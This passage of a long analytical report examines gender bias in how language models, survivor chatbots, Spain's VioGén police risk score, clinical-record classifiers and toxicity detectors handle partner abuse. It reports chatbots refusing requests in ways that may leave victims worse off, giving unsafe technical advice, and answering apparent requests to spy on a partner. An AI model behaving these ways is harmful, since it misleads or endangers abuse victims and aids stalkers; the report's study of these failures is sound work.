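Gemini's figures for female couples and male couples are identical on all ten measures. Gemini's answers involved some randomness, so this is very unlikely to be chance. The error seems to have affected the regression too, because the product of Gemini's three odds ratios for partner violence (0.827, 0.860 and 1.405) is almost exactly 1, as it would be if the two sets of answers were the same. Somebody probably copied one set over the other, and readers can't tell which is genuine. Gemini's results for mixed-sex couples may be fine, but any comparison with male couples is unreliable.

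The OpenAI model is listed as "GPT-5o" in most of the paper and as GPT-4o in the table of odds ratios, so it isn't certain which model gave these answers. Each model answered only once per text. That probably adds noise without favouring either gender, but it makes a gap of two posts meaningless.

No expert judged the 475 posts, so the study shows that the models answer inconsistently but not which answers were right. Llama answered "yes" to at least 30% of the stories in every gender pairing, and the OpenAI model to at most 17%. If only a tenth of the posts described partner violence, Llama's rates would be far too high, and its lower rate for men with female partners would be the more accurate one. The choice of model also affected the answers more than gender did. A man who asked Llama about his girlfriend would get a "yes" nearly twice as often as a woman who asked the OpenAI model about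 her boyfriend.

The prompt also gave the model unusual help by referring to one person as the perpetrator before the model had read the story. A man who isn't sure he is a victim wouldn't give a chatbot that hint.

### Larger tests of blame

Two larger studies had results in the same direction, though both examined blame rather than recognition of abuse. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, used 11,270 posts from another Reddit forum, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They made the same four gender versions of each post and had four models judge the poster.

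Changing a person's gender changed between 5% and 19% of the verdicts, depending on the model, and the changes mostly favoured women. Making the poster a woman cut the odds that the poster was blamed by 9% to 52%, while making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. The 9.2 is for GPT-5 mini, and again the odds ratio makes the effect look larger than it was, since the model's verdicts moved in women's favour by a net 4.8 percentage points across all the comparisons. If the woman who sends the messages asked such a model whether she was in the wrong, both effects would favour her, because she is a woman writing to a man.

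In a follow-up on 15% of the posts, the models rated female victims as more harmed and more in need of protection than male victims in the same stories, by about half a point or less on a ten-point scale.

In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They wrote 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator has clearly mistreated somebody and asks whether the behaviour was reasonable. GPT-5.4 put the whole blame on the narrator in 90% of its replies when a man had mistreated his girlfriend, but in only 68% when a woman had done the same to her boyfriend. The gap averaged 23 percentage points across ten models and was widest, at 26 points, for invasions of privacy, the category closest to watching somebody's windows. Models that reasoned at length before answering were no more even-handed.

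Another language model scored these replies. To check it, Si and colleagues had people compare 200 pairs of replies without knowing the narrator's gender, and the model's scores matched the majority's judgement about 80% of the time. The gap narrowed as the mistreatment became more severe but did not close.

In the intimate scenarios, Si and colleagues changed the gender of both people at once, so their results can't show whether the models were harder on men or more protective of women. In scenarios about workplaces and public places, they changed only the wrongdoer's gender, and the gap in full blame shrank to about 6 points. This fits the finding by Sharma and colleagues that the gender of the person affected matters more than the wrongdoer's. It fits the partner violence results less well. In those, a male perpetrator raised the rate of "yes", but none of the four models then said "yes"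 more often for a female victim than for a male one. In all three studies, a man mistreated by a woman does comparatively badly, but the results point to different reasons.

### Does a gap have to be a mistake?

One possible defence of the models is that partner abuse is partly a matter of power, so the same act can mean different things where power differs. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) takes this idea from Evan Stark, who shifted attention from counting assaults to the freedom a controlling partner takes away. *Digital Voices of Survival* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes Michael Johnson's related distinction between "situational couple violence", in which particular quarrels turn aggressive, often on both sides, and a lasting pattern of control, mostly by one partner.

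On this view, a slap or a demand for a password is more threatening from somebody who is stronger, controls the money or has a record of carrying out threats. Women suffer partner violence more often than men do, so a model given no other information about a couple might reasonably use gender as a clue to who holds the power. Swapping the pronouns may therefore change the situation, and a reader can't call a gap between the pairings bias without first showing that the two situations were equivalent.

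The argument has some force for very short accounts, but it weakens as an account gets longer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that, among people who describe a partner reading their phone, 8 in 100 women and 4 in 100 men are living with a controlling partner. Suppose also that an account contains details 20 times as likely where there is control as where there isn't.

| | Woman | Man |
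|---|---|---|
| Before any details | 8% | 4% |
| After details 20 times as likely under control | 63% | 45% |
| After a further detail 5 times as likely under control | 90% | 81% |

In the middle row, a model that must answer "yes" or "no" would tell the woman that it is abuse and the man that it isn't, even though the two probabilities are not far apart. One more fact, such as being afraid to go home, would raise both well above half, and a chatbot can ask about it. A helpline deciding where to open its next office has good reason to use the rates for whole groups, but a chatbot has the man's own account. Fear, money and isolation are better evidence of power than gender is, and he can tell the chatbot about all of them.

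The defence also predicts the wrong pattern. If the models' answers reflected power between men and women, they should identify partner violence most often when a man mistreats a woman. Prama and colleagues found that none of the four models did this. Grok and the OpenAI model answered "yes" marginally more often for male couples, and Llama did so most often for female couples. The argument that any male perpetrator is more dangerous because men are on average stronger can't explain Llama's result.

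### How chatbots answer someone who describes abuse

People who ask a chatbot for help rarely ask it to label their situation, so Chang and colleagues scripted a more realistic request. A woman explains that her boyfriend wants to see her location at all times, that he got upset when she refused, and that she now thinks she was wrong. She asks for help writing him an apology that takes all the blame and promises to comply. The researchers sent this request to seven models in June and July 2026, in nine languages and with several versions of the boyfriend's excuse, and collected 3,528 replies. They recorded whether the model wrote the apology and, separately, whether the reply named his behaviour as control, countered her self-blame and treated the decision as hers. Language models did most of the coding, and native speakers with experience of gender-based violence checked about 15% of it.

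GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter in any language. The other five models wrote it in 30% of their English replies and 80% of their Chinese ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash declined in 84% of its English replies and 2% of its Chinese ones. Many replies were contradictory. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash described the boyfriend's argument to the woman as a form of manipulation, then drafted a letter in which she agreed to share her location.

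The five models declined in 45% of cases when the boyfriend spoke only of love, in 67% when he said he wanted to protect her, and in 45% when he said an earlier partner had cheated on him. The models seem to decline less often when a controlling partner presents himself as the injured one than when he claims to be protective. This could harm the man with the messages, because his former partner could easily say that he broke her heart.

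Chang and colleagues count declining to write the letter as protective. This is debatable, because some people apologise to a violent partner to get through the night, and a refusal may leave them worse off. The standard partly allows for this, since a letter that keeps her boundary also counts as declining. But Chang and colleagues consulted no survivors. When Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) consulted survivors for *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, fear of retaliation was one of the most common reasons they gave for not following a chatbot's advice.

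The victim in the scripted request is also the expected kind, except that she blames herself. Chang and colleagues always used a woman with a boyfriend, so it is untested whether GPT-5.5 would be as firm with a man whose girlfriend wanted to track him.

### Tools built for survivors

Prakash and colleagues studied technology-facilitated abuse, in which a partner uses phones, shared accounts, trackers or cameras to monitor or harass someone. They asked 193 questions from research and online forums to two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and to two chatbots made for victims of partner violence, Aimee and Ruth. Aimee runs on a GPT model, and Ruth, which the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends, runs on Claude.

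Two researchers rated replies to real requests for help, 139 from GPT-4o and 43 from each of the others, and found fault with 86% of the replies. The specialised chatbots were no better than the general ones. Experts rated 74% of Aimee's replies unsafe, against 54% of GPT-4o's, and found 62% of Ruth's at least partly inaccurate. Most of the unsafe replies left out a warning, for instance that changing a password can alert the abuser and lead to worse abuse. Others gave advice that couldn't work, such as using a VPN (a service that hides a device's internet address) against spyware already on the phone.

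Some of the questions came from people who apparently wanted to spy on a partner, and Aimee and Ruth answered two thirds of these. Prakash and colleagues point out that a stalking app and a parental control app can do the same things, and that the difference lies in consent, intent and power. The models tended to treat parental control apps as harmless because app stores sell them. The power-difference argument applies here too, and in this case the models erred by ignoring power.

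The researchers also asked 114 people who had experienced such abuse to rate the replies. Participants felt most confident about following Aimee's advice, although the experts had rated it unsafe most often. They felt least confident about following Ruth's, which many found too long; one answer was 692 words. Survivors rated the replies that the experts considered faultless no higher than the rest, though there were only 22 such replies.

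These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Aimee and Ruth may have improved along with the models they run on. Better models don't solve privacy problems, though. Chang and colleagues cite a review of 36 domestic violence chatbots in which 16 had no privacy policy, a serious problem for someone whose partner reads their phone.

### Victims whom the tests leave out

The three gender-swapping studies are the best-controlled tests, but they used only men and women. They therefore leave out transgender and non-binary people, who perhaps experience partner violence at the highest rate. Prakash and colleagues cite a survey in which 54% of this group had experienced it, compared with nearly 30% of women worldwide.

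The posts about same-sex couples are mostly rewritten posts about heterosexual ones. The fairly high rates of "yes" for them are mildly reassuring. But few of the original posts would contain abuse that depends on a victim's sexuality, such as a threat to out the victim to their family, so these rates can't show whether a model recognises it.

LGBTQ+ people may also be less likely to ask a chatbot about relationship problems. For *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+. For a given relationship problem, LGBTQ+ participants were about 10 percentage points less likely to have used a chatbot than the others, though this is a rough estimate because the comparison group had only 13 people. LGBTQ+ participants mentioned worries about flattery and privacy, but some expected a chatbot to be less prejudiced than the people around them.

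Some design research on chatbots for abuse victims leaves out men. *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse* (Lombard, Butterby and colleagues, 2025) examined what women seeking help want from a chatbot and what they fear, including risks to their safety and privacy. A man might share these fears and also wonder whether the service is meant for him.

None of these tests varied the victim's age or disability. Changing a few words in a young person's post wouldn't be enough to test this, because older or disabled people can face different kinds of abuse. Few posts about a couple's quarrel describe a carer withholding medication or a son taking over his mother's bank account.

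## What happens when police and health services use automated abuse tools?

A police risk score can affect who gets protection, whereas a chatbot can only advise someone who describes abuse. Police in Spain, except in Catalonia and the Basque Country, have used a scoring system called VioGén since 2007. After a woman reports a partner or former partner, it estimates how likely he is to attack her again. Police open a case only when they already suspect an offence, so a low score means the estimated risk of another attack is low and doesn't show that she wasn't abused.

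### How VioGén produces a score

The officer who takes the report fills in a form. Under the current rules, which Spain's Interior Ministry set out in *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the victim never fills it in herself, and officers should check her account against witnesses, relatives, documents and the man's own version. When Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, examined the system for *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), the form had 35 indicators. They covered, for example, whether the man had used a weapon or shown extreme jealousy. The software turns the answers into a weighted sum:

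score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if the officer marked that indicator as present and 0 if not, and each w is the indicator's weight. In an earlier version, the designers gave extra weight to 13 indicators they linked to homicide, including death threats, harassment and the woman's belief that the man might kill her. A total of up to 9.353 counted as "unappreciated" risk, up to 21.886 as low, up to 34.715 as medium, up to 45.284 as high and anything above that as extreme.

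The designers chose these cut-offs partly to avoid missing cases and partly to match the number of women at each level to the protection that police could provide, so police resources influenced where low risk ended. Eticas probably goes too far in inferring that VioGén gives out only as many extreme scores as police can afford. The ministry states that the cut-offs stay fixed while the system runs and that it uses no machine learning, so a budget cut wouldn't change anyone's score.

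An officer who knows something the form leaves out can raise the level but not lower it. Each level has its own protection, from follow-up calls at the lowest to 24-hour surveillance at the highest. The table shows the number of active cases at each level on 31 October 2025, from the Interior Ministry's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025), and the deadline for the next routine reassessment.

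| Level | Active cases | Share | Reassessment within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,006 | 85.0% | 60 days with court measures in force, 90 without |
| Medium | 14,753 | 14.1% | 30 days |
| High | 988 | 0.9% | 7 days |
| Extreme | 23 | 0.02% | 72 hours |

The current version, VioGén-2, has been running since October 2024, and its rules took effect on 1 July 2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory. It no longer has an "unappreciated" risk level. The Interior Ministry explains that some women at that level later suffered serious attacks, which contradicted the label. Removing it makes the labels more accurate but doesn't by itself give anyone more protection. Police must also enter more information about each victim, which officials expect to improve the predictions, according to The New York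 Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

### How often low scores were wrong

The best-known figures on VioGén's errors come from The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The Interior Ministry told the newspaper that about 8% of women rated at negligible ("unappreciated") risk and 14% of those rated at low risk had reported being harmed again. The true rates are probably higher, because some women don't report a second attack.

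The ministry also said that current or former partners had killed 990 women since 2007, and that 247 of them had received a VioGén score. It would not disclose those scores, but the newspaper found 98 of them in judicial reports from 2010 to 2022. Of those 98, 55 were negligible or low.

The score appears to have had some predictive value, although it rated 55 of the 98 women who were killed as negligible or low risk. About 83% of active cases in 2024 were at those two levels, so a score with no predictive value would have put about 81 of the 98 there. By a rough calculation, women rated medium risk or above were nearly four times as likely to be killed as the rest. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. This is a fair point about some of the deaths, but not all of them. For example, Lobna Hemid's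 husband killed her seven weeks after police scored her as low risk in January 2022.

Eticas arrived at a similar proportion by a weaker method. It found 126 women killed between 2009 and 2019 who had previously reported abuse, and 71 of them had no protection order. Eticas treats these 71 as cases that VioGén scored too low. However, it never saw the scores, and judges decide on protection orders, so a woman with a low score can still get one. Hemid obtained a restraining order a few days after her low score, and Eticas' method would have counted her as someone the system had recognised. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* later said the 71 women were killed between 2003 and 2021 and gave risk levels for them, but neither the dates nor the risk levels match the audit.

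The audit's finding about group bias is also shaky. Among the women who were killed, 48 of the 100 with children had a protection order, compared with 6 of the 21 without. Eticas concludes that VioGén systematically gave childless women lower scores. But by a standard significance test, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if there were no real difference. A judge might also grant an order partly to protect the children.

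There is little evidence yet about VioGén-2. Madrid's regional government has asked for a review of the questionnaires because police had rated three of the last four women allegedly killed by partners there since October 2025 as low risk. Because 85% of active cases have that rating, a score with no predictive value would produce a similar proportion, but four deaths are far too few to judge the tool.

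The ministry's main defence is that homicide is too rare to predict well, and the arithmetic supports this. The developers say that the homicide scale they added in 2019 identifies 84% of cases that end in a killing and correctly clears 60% of the others. About 30 in every 100,000 women who report abuse are later killed. If the scale were applied to all 100,000, it would flag about 25 of those 30 women along with about 40,000 others, so roughly one flag in 1,600 would be right. The developers' published precision of 19% presumably comes from a sample in which killings were much more common.

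### What a low score cannot show

Protection changes the outcome that the score is meant to predict. Suppose that, without help, 10% of low-risk women and 40% of high-risk women would be attacked again. Police do little for the low-risk women but patrol the homes of the high-risk women, which prevents three quarters of the attacks on them. Both groups then have an attack rate of 10%. The scores would appear to predict nothing when checked against these records, although they had ranked the women correctly. A new model trained on the same records could learn that a weapon or a death threat hardly matters, and it would then recommend less protection for the women whom the patrols had protected.

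The same problem affects the claim that VioGén works. The ministry calls it an "incontestable fact" that the system has helped to reduce violence, and government figures show that repeat attacks fell from 40% of cases to about 15%. But many other things changed after 2007. If more women reported milder cases, for example, the rate would have fallen even if the score had no effect.

Juanjo Medina, a researcher at the University of Seville who has studied VioGén, told The New York Times that its effectiveness remains unclear. He said in The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) that the published research is fairly positive, but critics object that the evaluators work on the tool with the government.

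Researchers whom Eticas cites consider a control group impossible for legal and ethical reasons, since police would have to withhold protection from some women at random. The ministry could partly solve this by comparing women who scored just below and just above the cut-off between low and medium risk. It would not have to withhold any protection, but the comparison would miss attacks that women didn't report.

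### Whom the law covers

VioGén applies only to gender violence as Spain's Organic Law 1/2004 defines it, which is violence by men against women who are or were their wives or partners, whether or not the couple lived together. The man with the forty-one messages could still report his former partner for harassment, but police would not give him a VioGén score. Nor would they give one to a woman abused by a female partner or an elderly mother abused by her son. The system's error rates leave out these victims because they cover only people who received a score.

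The restriction has a rationale, since the law treats this violence as a product of inequality between men and women, and lawmakers can reasonably set up a special service for the largest group of victims. Letting police fill in the form for a man would also work badly. The designers built and tested an earlier version on 3,907 female victims from late 2015, so nobody knows whether the same weights would predict a woman's violence against a man.

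Many women the law does cover never get a score either. In a Spanish government survey that Eticas cites, only 21.7% of women who had suffered gender violence had reported it. Migrant women without papers who report violence risk deportation if a court doesn't confirm it. One migrant woman told Eticas that police had refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. She travelled to another city, where the police treated her well, and VioGén gave her a high score.

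### How police and judges use the score

Officers accept the score about 95% of the time. Eticas took this figure from a 2014 publication, and officials gave the same figure to the New York Times a decade later. Officers may be deferring to the software, or they may usually agree with it. To tell the difference, the ministry would need to know what officers would have decided on their own. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggests that people state their decision before they see the machine's.

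Judges sometimes rely on VioGén's risk scores too. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman reported that her husband had punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes another case, in which a judge let a father see his two daughters partly because police had estimated a low risk. The father killed them in 2018.

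A score that is too low can also prevent a warning to the judge. VioGén automatically alerts the judge when a combination of indicators suggests lethal violence, but only in cases rated medium risk or above. If the form rates a dangerous case below medium, the judge gets no such alert unless an officer raises the level.

British police rely more on officers' judgement. Their main tools for domestic abuse, DASH and DARA, are checklists rather than algorithms (NDTV, *Police Algorithm Said Woman Faces 'Medium' Risk, She Was Killed Weeks Later*, 2025). Because British law on domestic abuse covers victims of either sex, an officer could go through DASH with the man who received the messages. How seriously the officer took a case like his would then matter a great deal.

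### What the form asks

Even a sound formula gives poor results if the answers are wrong. Eticas and the Ana Bella Foundation, a survivors' organisation, interviewed 31 women who had gone through VioGén, and over 80% described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it soon after an attack, while in shock, and one had a panic attack and went to hospital. A woman called Luz told the New York Times that police repeatedly rated her as low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell them everything. Her rating rose to extreme after a specialist lawyer helped her. The interviewed women came through a single foundation, so the 80% figure can't be generalised to all victims.

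Women and lawyers also told Eticas that VioGén undervalues psychological abuse and newer kinds of abuse, such as stalking on social media. This criticism is only partly fair, because the form does ask about jealousy, harassment and control. But it reduces a long history of control to a few ticked boxes, and one lawyer complained that it leaves no room for explanation.

The form may also suit some women better than others. Women aged 65 or over account for only 2.4% of active cases, and 89% of them are rated low risk, compared with 85% of all women in the system. Older women may face less danger, or the questions may fit them badly, and the ministry's figures can't show which. One of the 13 homicide indicators is whether the woman has recently said she wants to leave, and a woman who depends on her husband for care might never say so.

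### Detecting violence in medical records

Doctors' notes leave room for explanation. Brazilian law requires health workers to report violence against their patients, but many cases go unreported. *Evaluating FrameNet-Based Semantic Modeling for Gender-Based Violence Detection in Clinical Records* (Dutra, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could find these unreported cases in records from the city of Recife. The software labels the scenes described in the text and the role each person plays. In a scene of physical harm, for instance, one person causes the harm and another suffers it.

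They trained a simple classifier on these labels and compared it with one that used only the structured fields, such as age, race, marital status, clinic location and diagnostic codes. F1 combines precision and recall into one score from 0 to 1.

| What the classifier used | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 83.8% | 75.6% | 0.772 |
| Free text and some structured fields | 83.2% | 75.9% | 0.771 |
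| Structured fields only | 70.1% | 34.5% | 0.461 |

Free text raised F1 by 0.31, and adding structured fields to it brought no further gain. In the classifier that used only structured fields, 19 of the 35 most influential features described the clinic's location, and four were race categories. Dutra and colleagues warn that such a model focuses on who the patient is instead of what happened, and so reinforces stereotypes. A patient who doesn't resemble the victims already on record could get a low score regardless of what the doctor wrote.

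The recall of 84% doesn't show how well the software finds overlooked victims. Most of the violent cases carried a diagnostic code for aggression or fell within two days of an official report of violence, so somebody had already recognised them. Most of the non-violent cases involved conditions with little connection to violence, such as COVID-19. Pregnancy was also prominent in the notes of confirmed victims. This may reflect a real danger, but a classifier that relies on it will be less useful for men and older women.

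An earlier study of Recife's records, *Frame Semantic Patterns for Identifying Underreporting of Notifiable Events in Healthcare* (Dutra, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2025), came closer to looking for overlooked cases. The researchers wrote 19 patterns, such as a relative or partner causing harm to the patient, and ran them on 21 million sentences. About 73% of the sentences matched by the eight final patterns did report violence. The researchers didn't measure recall. They also dropped every pattern for violence against LGBTQIA+, indigenous and disabled people, because each had fewer than ten matches. The patterns may have been poor, or doctors may seldom write such things down.

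The method failed on psychological violence in a different way. Searches for fear found fear of all sorts of things, and explicit threats were rare. The researchers found 110 accounts of psychological violence by accident, among sentences that a pattern for physical violence had wrongly picked out. Almost half described gaslighting, in which an abuser makes the victim doubt their own memory or judgement, and these accounts had little wording in common. About half of the 33 threats used an ordinary verb such as "say", so only the content was threatening. The method would have the same difficulty finding the woman's message about the man's light if he repeated it to his doctor.

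Live alerts could also expose abused patients to further harm, as Dutra and colleagues recognise. Their study used old records, from 2016 to 2022, and they are consulting data protection specialists before going further. They still have to settle which health staff should see the alerts.

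## Can gender and other group bias be trained out?

Classifiers that read online comments can use particular words as a shortcut, much as the Brazilian classifier used clinic locations and race categories. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that an early model trained on Wikipedia comments gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Park, Shin and Fung, 2018) reports that a model trained on sexist tweets classed "You are a good woman" as sexist.

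Debiasing means changing a model's data, training or output so that its errors fall more evenly on different groups. It has worked fairly well against wrong flags triggered by identity words such as "gay" and "woman". There is much less evidence that it helps victims whose abuse a detector misses.

### Measuring a gap between groups

The obvious test is to calculate the false-positive rate (FPR_g) and the false-negative rate (FNR_g, which is 1 minus recall) separately for each group g. A detector satisfies a standard called equality of odds if both rates are the same for every group. Dixon and colleagues express the shortfall as a single number for each kind of error, by adding up how far each group is from the overall rate:

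false-positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_g|

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 30% of harmless comments that mention women and 10% of those that mention men, with equal numbers of each. The overall rate is 20%, and each group's rate differs from it by 10 points. These differences add up to 20 points, the same as the gap between the two groups.

In this research, a group usually means the people a comment mentions. Developers seldom know who wrote or received a comment, so they can test a system on comments about gay people but not on comments sent to them. These measures would leave out a message such as "Your light was on until two again", which mentions no group.

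Equal error rates also don't make a flag equally reliable for every group. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues collected 1.8 million online comments for *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). Annotators considered 8% of all the comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. If a detector had 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on both sets, about 86% of its flags on comments mentioning homosexuality would be right, compared with about 58% of its flags on the full set. To make flags equally reliable, its makers would have to accept unequal error rates.

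Error rates depend on the threshold too, and each website that uses a service like Perspective chooses its own. Borkan and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, therefore measured how well a model ranks comments. They started with AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model scores a random abusive comment above a random harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. They calculated AUC on three selections of comments.

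| Measure | Abusive comments | Harmless comments | A low value warns of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | about the group | about the group | confusion within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | all others | about the group | wrong flags for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | about the group | all others | misses for the group |

In an invented set of eight comments, four mention gay people. Of those four, the two abusive ones score 0.95 and 0.85 and the two harmless ones 0.8 and 0.3. Of the other four, the abusive ones score 0.9 and 0.7 and the harmless ones 0.2 and 0.1. Within each group of four, both abusive comments score higher than both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1. The BPSN AUC compares the abusive comments that don't mention gay people (0.9 and 0.7) with the harmless ones that do (0.8 and 0.3). Three of the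 four pairs are in the right order, so it is 0.75. Any threshold low enough to catch the abusive comment at 0.7 also flags the harmless one at 0.8.

Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap, which measures shifts too small to spoil the ranking. For harmless comments, it is the chance that a comment about the group scores higher than a comment about anybody else, minus one half. Zero means no shift, and 0.5, the value in the invented example, is the maximum. An earlier measure from the same team, "pinned AUC", mixes a group's comments with a sample of all comments. It is unreliable when the share of toxic comments differs between groups, as it usually does. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) still describes it as a way to rank groups by bias.

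In a counterfactual test, the tester changes only the identity word or name in a sentence and compares the scores, so no groups of comments are needed. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) gives an example in which "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 for toxicity. The same sentence scored 0.80 with Katy Perry's name, 0.74 with Taylor Swift's and 0.69 with Rihanna's. A website with a threshold of 0.75 would have acted on the sentences about Timberlake and Perry but not the other two. The test shows that the score depended on something irrelevant, but four names can't show whether gender, race or something else about these singers caused the differences.

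### Adding harmless sentences

Dixon and colleagues traced the fault with "I am a gay man" to their training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the training comments were similar, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was

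0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 58%

A model that treated the word alone as a sign of toxicity would therefore have been right more often than not. Training did little to correct this because the data contained so few harmless uses of the word.

To correct this, Dixon and colleagues added harmless examples until the toxic share for each word matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short. They took the new text from Wikipedia's articles and assumed it was harmless. When they had 1,000 examples checked, 99.5% were harmless. They added 4,620 examples, under 4% of the dataset. By a rough calculation from their figures, about 3,200 of these were for the word "gay".

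They trained each version of the model ten times and tested it on 77,000 sentences made from templates, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]". The average AUC on these sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. A control model trained with 4,620 random extracts from Wikipedia articles scored 0.946 on the templates, so the gain came from the choice of examples, not the amount of data.

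Jigsaw built the same remedy into Perspective, and Borkan and colleagues compared the tool's first and sixth versions on template sentences. The last two columns of the table convert their average equality gap into the chance that a harmless sentence with the word scores higher than a harmless sentence about another group.

| Word | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Harmless sentence scores higher, version 1 | Harmless sentence scores higher, version 6 |
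|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 100% | 95% |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 97% | 91% |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 91% | 82% |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 76% | 82% |

In version 1, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" usually outscored a toxic sentence about somebody else, since 0.43 is below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Version 6 mostly fixed that, but a harmless sentence with the word still scored higher than one without it 95% of the time. Whether this matters depends on how a website uses the scores. If it deletes comments above a high threshold, many of the remaining differences have no effect. If it sends reviewers the highest-scoring comments first, comments about gay people will still be near the top.

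Results on real comments were weaker. Version 6 did better on comments of under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of the new examples, but its results changed little across comments of all lengths. The method only corrects for words that someone has listed, and results for groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless text, such as black and Asian people, did not improve even on short comments.

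*Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) tried to remove that dependence by discouraging a model from concentrating its attention on a few words, so training needs no list of identity words. The evaluation still needs one, because the paper calculates Borkan and colleagues' measures for each identity term and averages them. A word missing from the list could cause wrong flags without affecting the result.

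OpenAI has used a version of the added-examples method in its moderation model. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* describes templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence counts as hateful if the subject is a demographic group and safe if it is an object such as "black blanket". Adding 69,000 such sentences to an earlier version of the model raised its average score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure that combines precision and recall across thresholds. OpenAI says this reduced bias only "to some degree".

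### Swapping genders

Park and colleagues tested three methods of reducing gender bias. They started with 18,000 tweets that an earlier team had collected by searching for terms such as "feminazi". A third of the tweets were labelled sexist. Words for women appeared often in the sexist tweets and too rarely in harmless ones.

Their first method used debiased word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned from a large body of text, and words used in similar ways get similar numbers. The debiasing method finds a direction g among these numbers that separates words like "he" from words like "she", and removes it from words that ought to be neutral:

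w′ = w − (w · g) g

Gender swapping is simpler. For each training tweet that mentions a man, the researchers added a copy that mentions a woman, and vice versa, keeping the same label. An insult then has the same label whichever gender it mentions. Finally, they trained a model on 60,000 tweets labelled for general abuse, which had much less gender bias, and then trained it on the sexist tweets.

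To measure the effect, they built 576 pairs of template sentences that differed only in gender. The table shows results for one of their models, a small neural network that processes a sentence word by word, averaged over ten runs. The gaps are the equality differences defined above, in percentage points.

| Method | AUC on real tweets | AUC on templates | Gap in misses | Gap in wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
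| None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 30.1 | 25.4 |
| Debiased embeddings | 0.882 | 0.658 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Gender swapping | 0.879 | 0.657 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Embeddings and swapping | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Larger dataset first | 0.874 | 0.761 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| All three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 8.1 | 5.9 |

Embeddings and swapping together cut the gap in misses by 98% and the gap in wrong flags by 89%, which is the source of the paper's headline claim to reduce gender bias by 90 to 98%. But the resulting model ranked an abusive template sentence above a harmless one only about two times in three, compared with one in two for guessing. Its errors were equal for men and women mainly because it did poorly on both. Using all three methods left larger gaps but ranked the sentences correctly 85% of the time, and a platform would surely be better off with that model, despite its slightly lower score on real tweets.

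Perhaps more usefully, models trained only on the larger dataset had gaps of under five points before any debiasing, and the best ranked 99.9% of the template pairs correctly. Park and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's size, balance and more systematic collection.

All the models trained on the sexist tweets were biased towards flagging words for women, so they presumably missed more of the insults to men. Gender swapping gives such a model thousands of insults to men to learn from and closes most of the gap, so here debiasing should help male victims, whom the original data left out.

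Swapping gendered words wouldn't help the man with the forty-one messages. The woman's message about his light contains no gendered words, so the swapped copy is the same sentence with the same label, "not abusive". His case is unusual because of who sent the message to whom, and that information isn't in the text.

### Bias that survives the repair

In Park's experiments, debiased embeddings alone widened the gap in wrong flags for all three kinds of model. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, found a similar effect in software that predicts a person's occupation. They explain that the standard debiasing method can give a classifier clearer information about gender. Bias in the decisions went up, even though bias in the embeddings may have gone down by the usual measure. A fairly small change to the method avoided this.

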